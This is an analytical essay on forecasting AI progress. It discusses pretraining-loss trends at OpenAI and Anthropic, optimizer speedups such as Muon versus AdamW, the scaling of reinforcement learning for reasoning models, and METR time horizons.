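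That average could still be too slow, because it includes the two years in which OpenAI reportedly couldn't scale up its runs. A company that has solved that problem should improve faster than an average that includes those years. The loss also fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other.

### AI-assisted research

AI systems may also have sped up pretraining research, in which case the acceleration could last, or even increase as the systems improve. The best evidence comes from a METR assessment of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR found that the company's models have been gaining capability about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI assistance with research probably caused most of the increase.

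nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that now extends to November 2026, disputes the cause. OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in slope in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If AI assistance caused the second speed-up, it is odd that an earlier one of about the same size happened before coding agents were much use. nostalgebraist suggests that both came from reinforcement learning on a large scale, and that Anthropic simply got there later.

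This is a reasonable objection to METR's account of Anthropic, but it can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning (RL) stage. According to Techkoll, Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also reports that large-scale RL greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing the loss. METR's finding is similarly limited here because it concerns another company and a measure that includes the effects of RL.

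Anthropic's pretraining losses, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 in response to Pachocki, provide a better comparison. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's break, Anthropic should have a similar one, since it had comparable tools at about the same time. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

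That pattern suggests that much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. Both companies may also have had a smaller speed-up, and AI assistance is a plausible cause. The companies used different test data, so the sizes of their accelerations aren't directly comparable. On this evidence, the date for 0.69 is more likely than not to fall between spring 2027 and mid-2028.

### Problems with the test data

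Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart could be an artefact. The test consists of code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code. A model can improve at predicting code without improving as much at everything else. Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss for a similar reason, since models trained on different text have different advantages on any fixed test. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

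The best check so far is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all of it newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, so a model that was good at predicting code was usually good at predicting the rest. This makes it less likely that the focus on code produced the whole break. But losses on individual datasets were less strongly correlated than losses on the mixtures, and OpenAI used code from a single company. Ivanov also didn't test any of OpenAI's leading closed models.

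Another problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens are 5 percent longer on average, the same text contains fewer of them, and an equally good model has a loss per token about 5 percent higher. At GPT-4's level, that is a rise of nearly 0.05, or more than two years of progress on METR's first line. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden real improvement after GPT-4 and made the plateau look flatter. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

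Loss also fell faster at Anthropic, on different data, which is further evidence against an artefact, but the acceleration there was too faint to confirm one as strong as OpenAI's. METR, however, found no matching break in either its own capability index or Epoch AI's, both of which combine many tests into one score. OpenAI's chart could exaggerate the improvement, or loss and the indices could measure different things.

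### Why loss doesn't predict abilities

Forecasting a model's loss does little to predict which abilities it will have. After OpenAI published its chart, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the vertical axis. Pachocki gave his figure of 0.76 for major mathematical results after those results, so it isn't a successful prediction.

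Part of the difficulty is that the loss is an average over every token, while a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token text gives the answer to a hard problem. If a model raises its probability for that token from 10 to 90 percent, the loss on the text falls by only 0.002. The model has learned to solve the problem, but the change is far too small to notice on OpenAI's chart.

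Long tasks also turn gradual improvements into sudden ones. If a model must get 100 tokens right and has a 95 percent chance on each, it succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 99 percent lowers the loss on those tokens by only 0.04 nats per token, but the model then succeeds 37 percent of the time. Even with an exact forecast of the loss, predicting the success rate would still require knowing how many tokens the task needs and how closely their probabilities follow the average.

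A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on whether it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. The loss includes only the probability of the correct token, so two models with the same loss can choose different answers.

Post-training further weakens the connection between pretraining loss and capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. A forecast based only on that loss would have predicted almost no progress between them, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

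Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. Among the 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came without any improvement in loss. That share is very uncertain, with a range of 35 to 75 percent, and may differ for closed models.

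Three METR researchers have proposed a possible reason why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend and the capability indexes didn't. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Both indexes let models write a lot before answering, so a model can raise its score by using that output better while its loss stays the same. OpenAI's models seem to have done this between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If this skill then improved more slowly while pretraining progress sped up, the two changes could have cancelled out in the scores. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

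Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He disagrees with Pachocki mainly about using it to set limits on AI development. Lorica describes two of Anthropic's concerns. Developers under a limit on pretraining would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. In either case, capability could keep rising while the loss stayed at the limit.

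## New optimizers: speedups that shrink in larger models

An optimizer sets how far each parameter moves at every training step. Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, and most have claimed to reach the same loss with 1.4 to 2 times less training. A careful comparison, first released in September 2025, found speedups of at most 1.4 times in small models and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. If that decline continued, the new optimizers would give little or no speedup in leading models. But a later study found that the gain held steady as models grew once the optimizer settings were scaled differently with model size, and one developer has used a new optimizer to train a model with about a trillion parameters.

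### From gradients to updates

At each training step, the model processes some text and the training program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each parameter against its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient $g$ and of its square:

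$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, it then changes the parameter $w$ by this amount:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(\lambda w + \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}\right)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the weight decay $\lambda$ pulls the parameter towards zero. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a gradient has been steady for many steps, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are about the same size, so the parameter moves by about $\eta$ whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ is close to zero and the parameter hardly moves.

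AdamW treats every parameter separately, but most of a language model's parameters belong to matrices that turn a layer's inputs into its outputs. Matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon, Soap and Shampoo, use the gradients of a whole matrix to work out each update. Muon splits the averaged gradient $M$ into independent directions, each with its own strength, and makes the strengths roughly equal:

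$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; UV^{\top}$$

$\Sigma$ holds the strengths, and $U$ and $V$ describe the directions. The exact calculation is slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its four gradients have been steady at

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

AdamW moves all four parameters by the same amount, which can only raise or lower the two outputs together. Muon's update is proportional to

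$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This also changes the difference between the outputs, a direction that is 19 times weaker in $M$ and that AdamW's update misses.

### A comparison with equal tuning

The usual measure of an optimizer is its speedup:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{new}}}$$

$D_{\text{new}}$ is the amount of text used with the new optimizer, and $D_{\text{AdamW}}$ is the amount AdamW would need to reach the same loss with a model of the same size. A speedup of 1.4 saves 29 percent of the training, and a speedup of 1.1 saves 9 percent.

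Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the standard amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned every optimizer the same way, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones.

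No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers were the fastest, but their speedup fell from about 1.3 times for models of up to 520 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size they no longer had an advantage in benchmark scores. After the longest runs, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2 percent over ten tests and the one trained with Muon averaged 67.0 percent.

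The speedup shrank in larger models but grew with more training text. Muon performed best in shorter runs, but Soap overtook it at 16 times the standard amount of text in both model sizes tested.

### How early gains become inflated

Many of the original papers compared a new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW, often using settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore show a twofold speedup over the old settings without being any better than a better-tuned AdamW.

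Even a fairly careful comparison can mislead. The developers of the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. With proper shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speedup in models under 500 million parameters.

Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues calculate that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in compute (*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, 2025). A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore easily hide a real speedup or create a false one.

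Some papers also compared optimizers before the end of training. When developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, the loss falls quickly, by an amount that depends on the optimizer. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during this phase. Changing the weight decay alone could make the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. Some reinforcement learning methods also outperform others early in training but fall behind later.

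Another large benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), ranked the optimizers differently. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models, and at 720 million parameters the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, which both build on AdamW and are not matrix-based. Wen and colleagues, who had found Muon faster than MARS, attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text processed in each step. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with small batches, in which gradients are noisy, and MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise.

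Both studies found that short runs can overstate the advantage of new optimizers. In Semenov and colleagues' smallest models, many methods beat AdamW after one or two billion tokens, but AdamW narrowed the gap with Soap and a version of Muon as training continued. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that more text increased the speedup. Loss curves flatten over time, so closing a small gap in loss late in a run can take as much extra text as closing a larger gap early on.

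### Extending the decline

Suppose a forecaster takes the two end figures, 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, and extends them as a log-linear trend. The speedup at $N$ billion parameters is then

$$S(N) = 1.1 - 0.28\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{1.2}$$

On the log-linear trend, $S$ reaches 1, meaning no gain, at about 2.7 billion parameters. If $S$ instead falls linearly with parameter count, it reaches 1 at about 1.6 billion. If the gain above 1 follows a power law, it never disappears, but it is only about 0.2 percent at a trillion parameters. Before rounding, the two speedups could have been anywhere from 1.35 to 1.45 and from 1.05 to 1.15, so the log-linear trend could reach 1 anywhere between 1.6 and 8 billion parameters.

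Wen and colleagues extrapolated more carefully by fitting a scaling law to each optimizer. They predicted that Muon would have slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the standard amount of text. Their formulas give a difference of about 0.002, which is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). The lowest losses the two formulas allow also differ by 0.07, although this floor is supposed to depend on the text and not on the optimizer. These fits can't show which optimizer is better at 7 billion parameters, let alone at a trillion.

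The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, hundreds of times the size at which the log-linear trend predicts no gain. K2's success shows that Muon works at that scale and that Moonshot thought it worth using. But without an AdamW run of the same size, it doesn't show whether Muon sped up training, or by how much. Moonshot may have relied on its own earlier tests, which found a steady twofold speedup between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Those tests used only the standard amount of text, and Wen and colleagues criticise them for comparing models before the end of training.

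### Settings that have to change with size

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the speedup had shrunk because researchers chose the wrong settings for larger models. They worked out how the settings should change with a model's width, roughly the number of values each layer passes to the next.

AdamW moves each parameter by about the learning rate $\eta$, however large the matrix is. In a layer with twice as many inputs, these changes add up to about twice the change in each output, so developers should halve the learning rate when they double the width. Muon fixes the strength of the whole matrix's update, so for a square matrix its learning rate should stay the same. Lowering it as with AdamW would make the steps in a large model too small.

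Weight decay also needs adjusting. It shrinks each parameter by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, and Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should halve when the width doubles, for every optimizer they tested. With AdamW this happens automatically because $\eta$ has already halved, but with Muon the developer has to halve $\lambda$.

They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used these rules to set up models with up to 1.4 billion. The speedups from Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed at around 1.4 times. When they applied a rule that works for AdamW to Muon, its speedup in the largest model dropped below 1.1 times.

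| Test of Muon | Model sizes (parameters) | Speedup, smallest model | Speedup, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi's developers | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Muon's own rules | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues, AdamW's rule | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | 1.4 | Under 1.1 |

This probably explains at least part of the decline that Wen and colleagues found. They adjusted Muon's learning rate as the models grew but kept $\lambda$ fixed, because a single value had come within 0.0064 of the best loss in all their initial tests on smaller models. For the largest model and the longest run, their fitted curve for AdamW implies that lowering the loss by 0.0064 takes about 13 percent more text, which is more than the whole speedup they reported in that setting.

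Qiu and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about Muon's potential, and it removes the main reason to expect the gain to vanish at 2.7 billion parameters. But it covers only a sevenfold range of model sizes and one ratio of text to parameters, so it doesn't show that a 1.4-fold gain would persist at a trillion parameters.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GradPower*, also report a steady gain. They raise the size of each gradient to the power of 1.2, keep its sign, and pass the result to AdamW. Compared with ordinary AdamW, this lowered the final loss by about the same amount in models from 66 million to 2 billion parameters. However, the only AdamW setting they tuned was the peak learning rate. They set $\beta_2$ to 0.95, which Semenov and colleagues found worse than 0.999 in longer runs. Part of the steady gain could come from an AdamW baseline that was slightly weak at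 every size.

### Gains that grow with scale

An optimizer's speedup is one example of a compute-equivalent gain, which forecasters use to compare very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute $C$ and measure its performance.
2. Add the improvement, keep the training compute the same, and measure again.
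3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that would reach the better performance without the improvement.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Davidson and colleagues applied this to techniques that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Each figure applied to the model size in the original experiment, and they left open how the gains change with scale.

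Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-a}$ with the old method and as $C^{-a'}$ with the new one. The gain is then

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-a/a'}$$

where $C$ is the old method's compute. If the exponents are equal, the gain is constant. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows with scale, and if it is smaller, the gain shrinks.

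LSTMs, a network design that processes text one token at a time, were common before 2017. Transformers have since replaced them in nearly all large language models. The measured exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The two fitted curves, extended to lower compute, meet at about $10^{13}$ operations, so a test at that scale would have given no reason to switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

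Most other changes gave small, roughly constant gains. The advantage of AdamW over SGD, for instance, hardly changed with scale, which makes a constant gain from Muon more plausible. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to an improvement of 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 times.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets of about $10^{22}$ operations and estimated that better algorithms had made training 3,360 times more efficient than with LSTMs. The switch to Transformers and the 2022 correction to the rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text accounted for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both changes matter more as compute grows. At $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain could be as small as 20 times.

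This estimate depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and doubts that the pattern holds at every scale. It also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Gains of this kind can't easily explain that improvement, and better data is a more likely cause.

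Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that gains don't depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this assumption because there is too little data to test the alternative. Patel and Han suggest that their yearly gains fell short of the usual threefold estimate partly because their training runs were too small to show gains that appear only at larger scales.

If gains depend on scale, part of what looks like a steady rate of invention is growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. As compute grows, the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year even if nobody invents anything new, but they stay only twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who extended the first trend would predict rapid algorithmic progress, but none of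 it would be an improvement on current methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against projecting past progress forward. Such projections are safest while compute keeps growing at its past rate and least reliable if that growth slows.

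## Reinforcement learning for reasoning models: a fast start from a small budget

Reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers brought a large gain, whereas a new optimizer brings a modest one at best. OpenAI released the first models trained this way, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on one broad index has risen more than twice as fast as the scores of models without this training. Early gains were cheap because companies had spent so little on RL before, and according to two forecasts from 2025, the cheap gains would soon run out. By November 2026, progress had not slowed, and forecasters were arguing about whether it had sped up a second time.

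### Learning from checkable answers

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. To make one, developers take a pretrained language model and train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a numerical answer or code that has to pass tests. Khatri and colleagues used a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. One of their training steps works roughly like this:

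1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 problems.
2. A program scores each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. For each problem, the program subtracts the average score of the 16 solutions from each solution's own score.
4. Training makes solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Nobody has to show the model a good solution. But if all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, each one gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the current model solves only some of the time, and they have to find harder ones as it improves.

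### Why the first gains were cheap

The Chinese company DeepSeek published more than most companies about how it trained its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the RL stage took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations and cost about $1 million, or 20 percent of the cost of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give only 3.75 percent for R1-Zero, a closely related model. Their figure is based on 100,000 chip-hours, which would cost $200,000 at Epoch AI's typical price of $2 an hour. The two estimates differ by a factor of about five, but both are small compared with the cost of the base model.

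Other companies used even less compute for RL, under 1 percent of pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But both models had first been trained on examples of reasoning generated by other reasoning models, so they partly relied on RL that other developers had already done.

When RL is such a small part of the total compute, a developer can increase it tenfold without raising the total much. Toby Ord points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this changes quickly. In the table, pretraining compute is set to 1.

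| RL compute | Total training compute | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions or billions. He called this a "crossover point", at which a new method is early on its scaling curve and can make big gains quickly.

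### When would RL compute stop growing so fast?

OpenAI said it had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI took this to mean RL compute, and asked how long a tenfold increase every three to five months could continue. The largest training runs at the time used a little over $10^{26}$ operations. If the leading companies were using about as much RL compute as R1, they could increase it by about 2.2 orders of magnitude before reaching that scale, which would take 7 to 11 months. If o3 had already used ten times as much as R1, reaching it would take 4 to 6 months.

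After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four. Epoch AI concluded that RL could reach the limit within about a year and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

This forecast is mostly about the supply of compute and rests on simple arithmetic. Its starting level is uncertain because OpenAI had not published the absolute compute of o1 or o3. Epoch AI also named several reasons why progress might not track compute. Developers might run out of suitable problems, or spend most of their compute on experiments that aren't counted in the final run. Or most of the gains so far might have come from better data or algorithms, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

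### How much does each tenfold buy?

Ord argued, in a post from October 2025 that he revised in November, that RL also gives a poor return on each tenfold increase in compute. He estimated the returns from OpenAI's charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for US high-school students. In the chart for o1, 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent. Using 100 times more compute to let the model reason for longer raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. A later chart covers four tenfold increases in RL compute, from early versions of o1 to the finished o3, and the score rises from 26 to 88 percent. That is about 15 points per tenfold increase, half the return from longer reasoning.

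Ord found the same ratio by comparing models. At equal scores, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. If each model had ten times the RL compute of the one before, then a tenfold increase in RL improved scores as much as tripling the length of reasoning. For GPT-5, the tenfold increase is Ord's assumption.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord added an older estimate that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more compute at the time of use. Each tenfold of the latter takes two tenfolds of RL, so

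$$10^2 \text{ in pretraining} \approx 10^3 \text{ in use} \approx 10^6 \text{ in RL}$$

The pretraining compute of OpenAI's models grew roughly a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By this estimate, matching the improvement from one of those steps with RL alone would take a million times more RL compute. Ord calculated that such a run would use about five years of the world's electricity production if the company's RL already costs as much as its pretraining. He thought 10 or 100 times more RL might bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

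Ord had also argued that RL works largely by making longer reasoning useful. He compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and found that the reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was only slightly better than its predecessor with the same number of tokens. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the previous model with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Epoch AI made the same assumption and finds it plausible because Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgrade of the older model.

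The distinction matters for costs. A company pays for training once, but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

### Objections to Ord's estimate

RL can't always be traded for longer reasoning at the same rate. If 10,000 times more RL were always worth 100 times more reasoning, a company could skip the RL and let the pretrained model write 100 times as much. A pretrained model would probably stop improving long before that. Critics told Ord that the main benefit of RL is to raise the level at which extra reasoning stops helping. Ord largely agrees, but replies that users still have to pay for the extra reasoning. There is a separate disagreement about whether they would. Few people with a $20 subscription would pay 100 times more for a somewhat better answer, but a business might for a model that can finish much longer projects.

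Critics also questioned Ord's explanation for the low return. In RL, a solution thousands of tokens long yields a single right-or-wrong signal, while pretraining provides a signal at every token. Ord estimates that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation. But a constant disadvantage doesn't make a curve less steep. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its curve would lie four powers of ten further right on a logarithmic compute axis and rise at the same rate.

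For the slope to be lower, RL has to become less efficient as training continues. Longer solutions could have this effect. In R1-style training, the average solution grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If length grows as $n^k$ after $n$ steps, total compute grows as $n^{k+1}$, so

$$\log n = \frac{\log C}{k+1} + \text{constant}$$

With $k = 1$, 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If scores depend on the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute raises them half as much as it would if steps grew in proportion to compute. This explains part of the low return, and developers could reduce the effect by limiting the length of solutions.

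One critic guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining does for the same gain, while Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. If the critic is right, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than a million times more. The range is wide because there is little evidence. Ord's ratio combines two rough estimates, and an error in either has a very large effect on the final figure because it changes the number of tenfold increases.

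AIME was also a poor test for predicting further progress, because o3's score was already close to the maximum. Extending the straight line through another tenfold increase gives an impossible 103 percent. A saturating curve with a ceiling of 100, drawn through 26 and 88 percent, gives 94, a gain of only six points even if the next tenfold increase improved the model as much as the last one did.

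### Predicting the rest of an RL run

Ord worked from published charts, while Khatri and colleagues ran their own experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They held back 1,000 maths problems from training and measured how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted a saturating curve, which gave more stable results than a power law provided they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

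In their main test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and found that the rest of the run closely followed the prediction. They did the same with a larger model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and checking it up to 45,000. The results are good, but the predictions extend to only 2 and 2.8 times the compute used for fitting, while OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss extended to 10,000 times.

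The experiments are more informative about recipes. Khatri and colleagues compared many versions of RL and found that some choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. For instance, the formula that turns scores into parameter changes had a large effect on the ceiling, but the order in which the model sees problems had little. Some methods that looked better on a small budget had lower ceilings and fell behind in longer runs, as some optimizers do.

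A change in numerical precision had one of the largest effects. In these experiments, one set of processors generates the solutions and another does the training. Both calculate the probability of each token, but they use different code, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. The training formula uses the ratio of the two probabilities, so these small differences interfere with learning. Khatri and colleagues followed an earlier suggestion by the company MiniMax and calculated the model's last layer with more digits, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

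A forecaster with the first curve would have concluded that no amount of compute could bring the pass rate to 0.55. Even if the curve fit the data very well, that conclusion would have been wrong, because the ceiling came from a rounding problem, not from RL in general. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which also has a fitted ceiling of 0.61. In their comparison, it beat the recipes behind several well-known models.

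The curve applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training data, and the held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate set of AIME problems also rose steadily, which suggests that the model had learned more than the quirks of one collection. But AIME is still mathematics with checkable answers, so the experiments give no reason to expect the same curve for tasks such as choosing a research project.

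### A better base model changes the curve

The larger model in these experiments had a higher ceiling and better AIME scores. The results of RL therefore depend on the starting model, and a company that improves its pretraining gets a new RL curve.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, the progress between those models came from RL, longer reasoning and other later stages, and little of it from pretraining. That fits the nearly flat pretraining loss that OpenAI reported for those years.

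Pretraining loss still matters to RL, and Kaplan says it can be used to predict how strong a model will be. When OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, forecasts based on RL with an older base model became less relevant.

### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 on four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a combined index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

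To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the earliest few models, predicted the scores of later ones, then added one model to the fitted data and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the next six months. It also removed single models or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would perform best.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. On these, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the new method brought a one-off jump as well as a steeper trend. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

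The tests on later data make this better evidence than a curve chosen only because it fits the past. But the pair of lines relies on the distinction between reasoning and other models, which no forecaster had in early 2024. Forecasters could have used the lines to predict how reasoning models would improve once a few existed, but not to predict that such models would arrive.

Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their RL on such conditions. WeirdML's records also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

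The timing is less clear than the two lines suggest. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 a year for models without reasoning. Another Epoch AI analysis put the change in the index's trend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and the change in METR's time horizons in October. These dates are based on a small number of releases and could easily be off by several months. Developers also began using more RL and longer outputs at around the same time, so the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

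### METR's time horizons

The time horizon has become the most widely quoted measure of this progress. METR runs each model six times on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People have completed most of the same tasks, so METR knows roughly how long each one takes. It then fits a curve of this form:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

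Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$, a model would complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

Real results vary more from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

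Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives doubling times up to August 2025. Faisal's figure for November 2026 was 3.6 months.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
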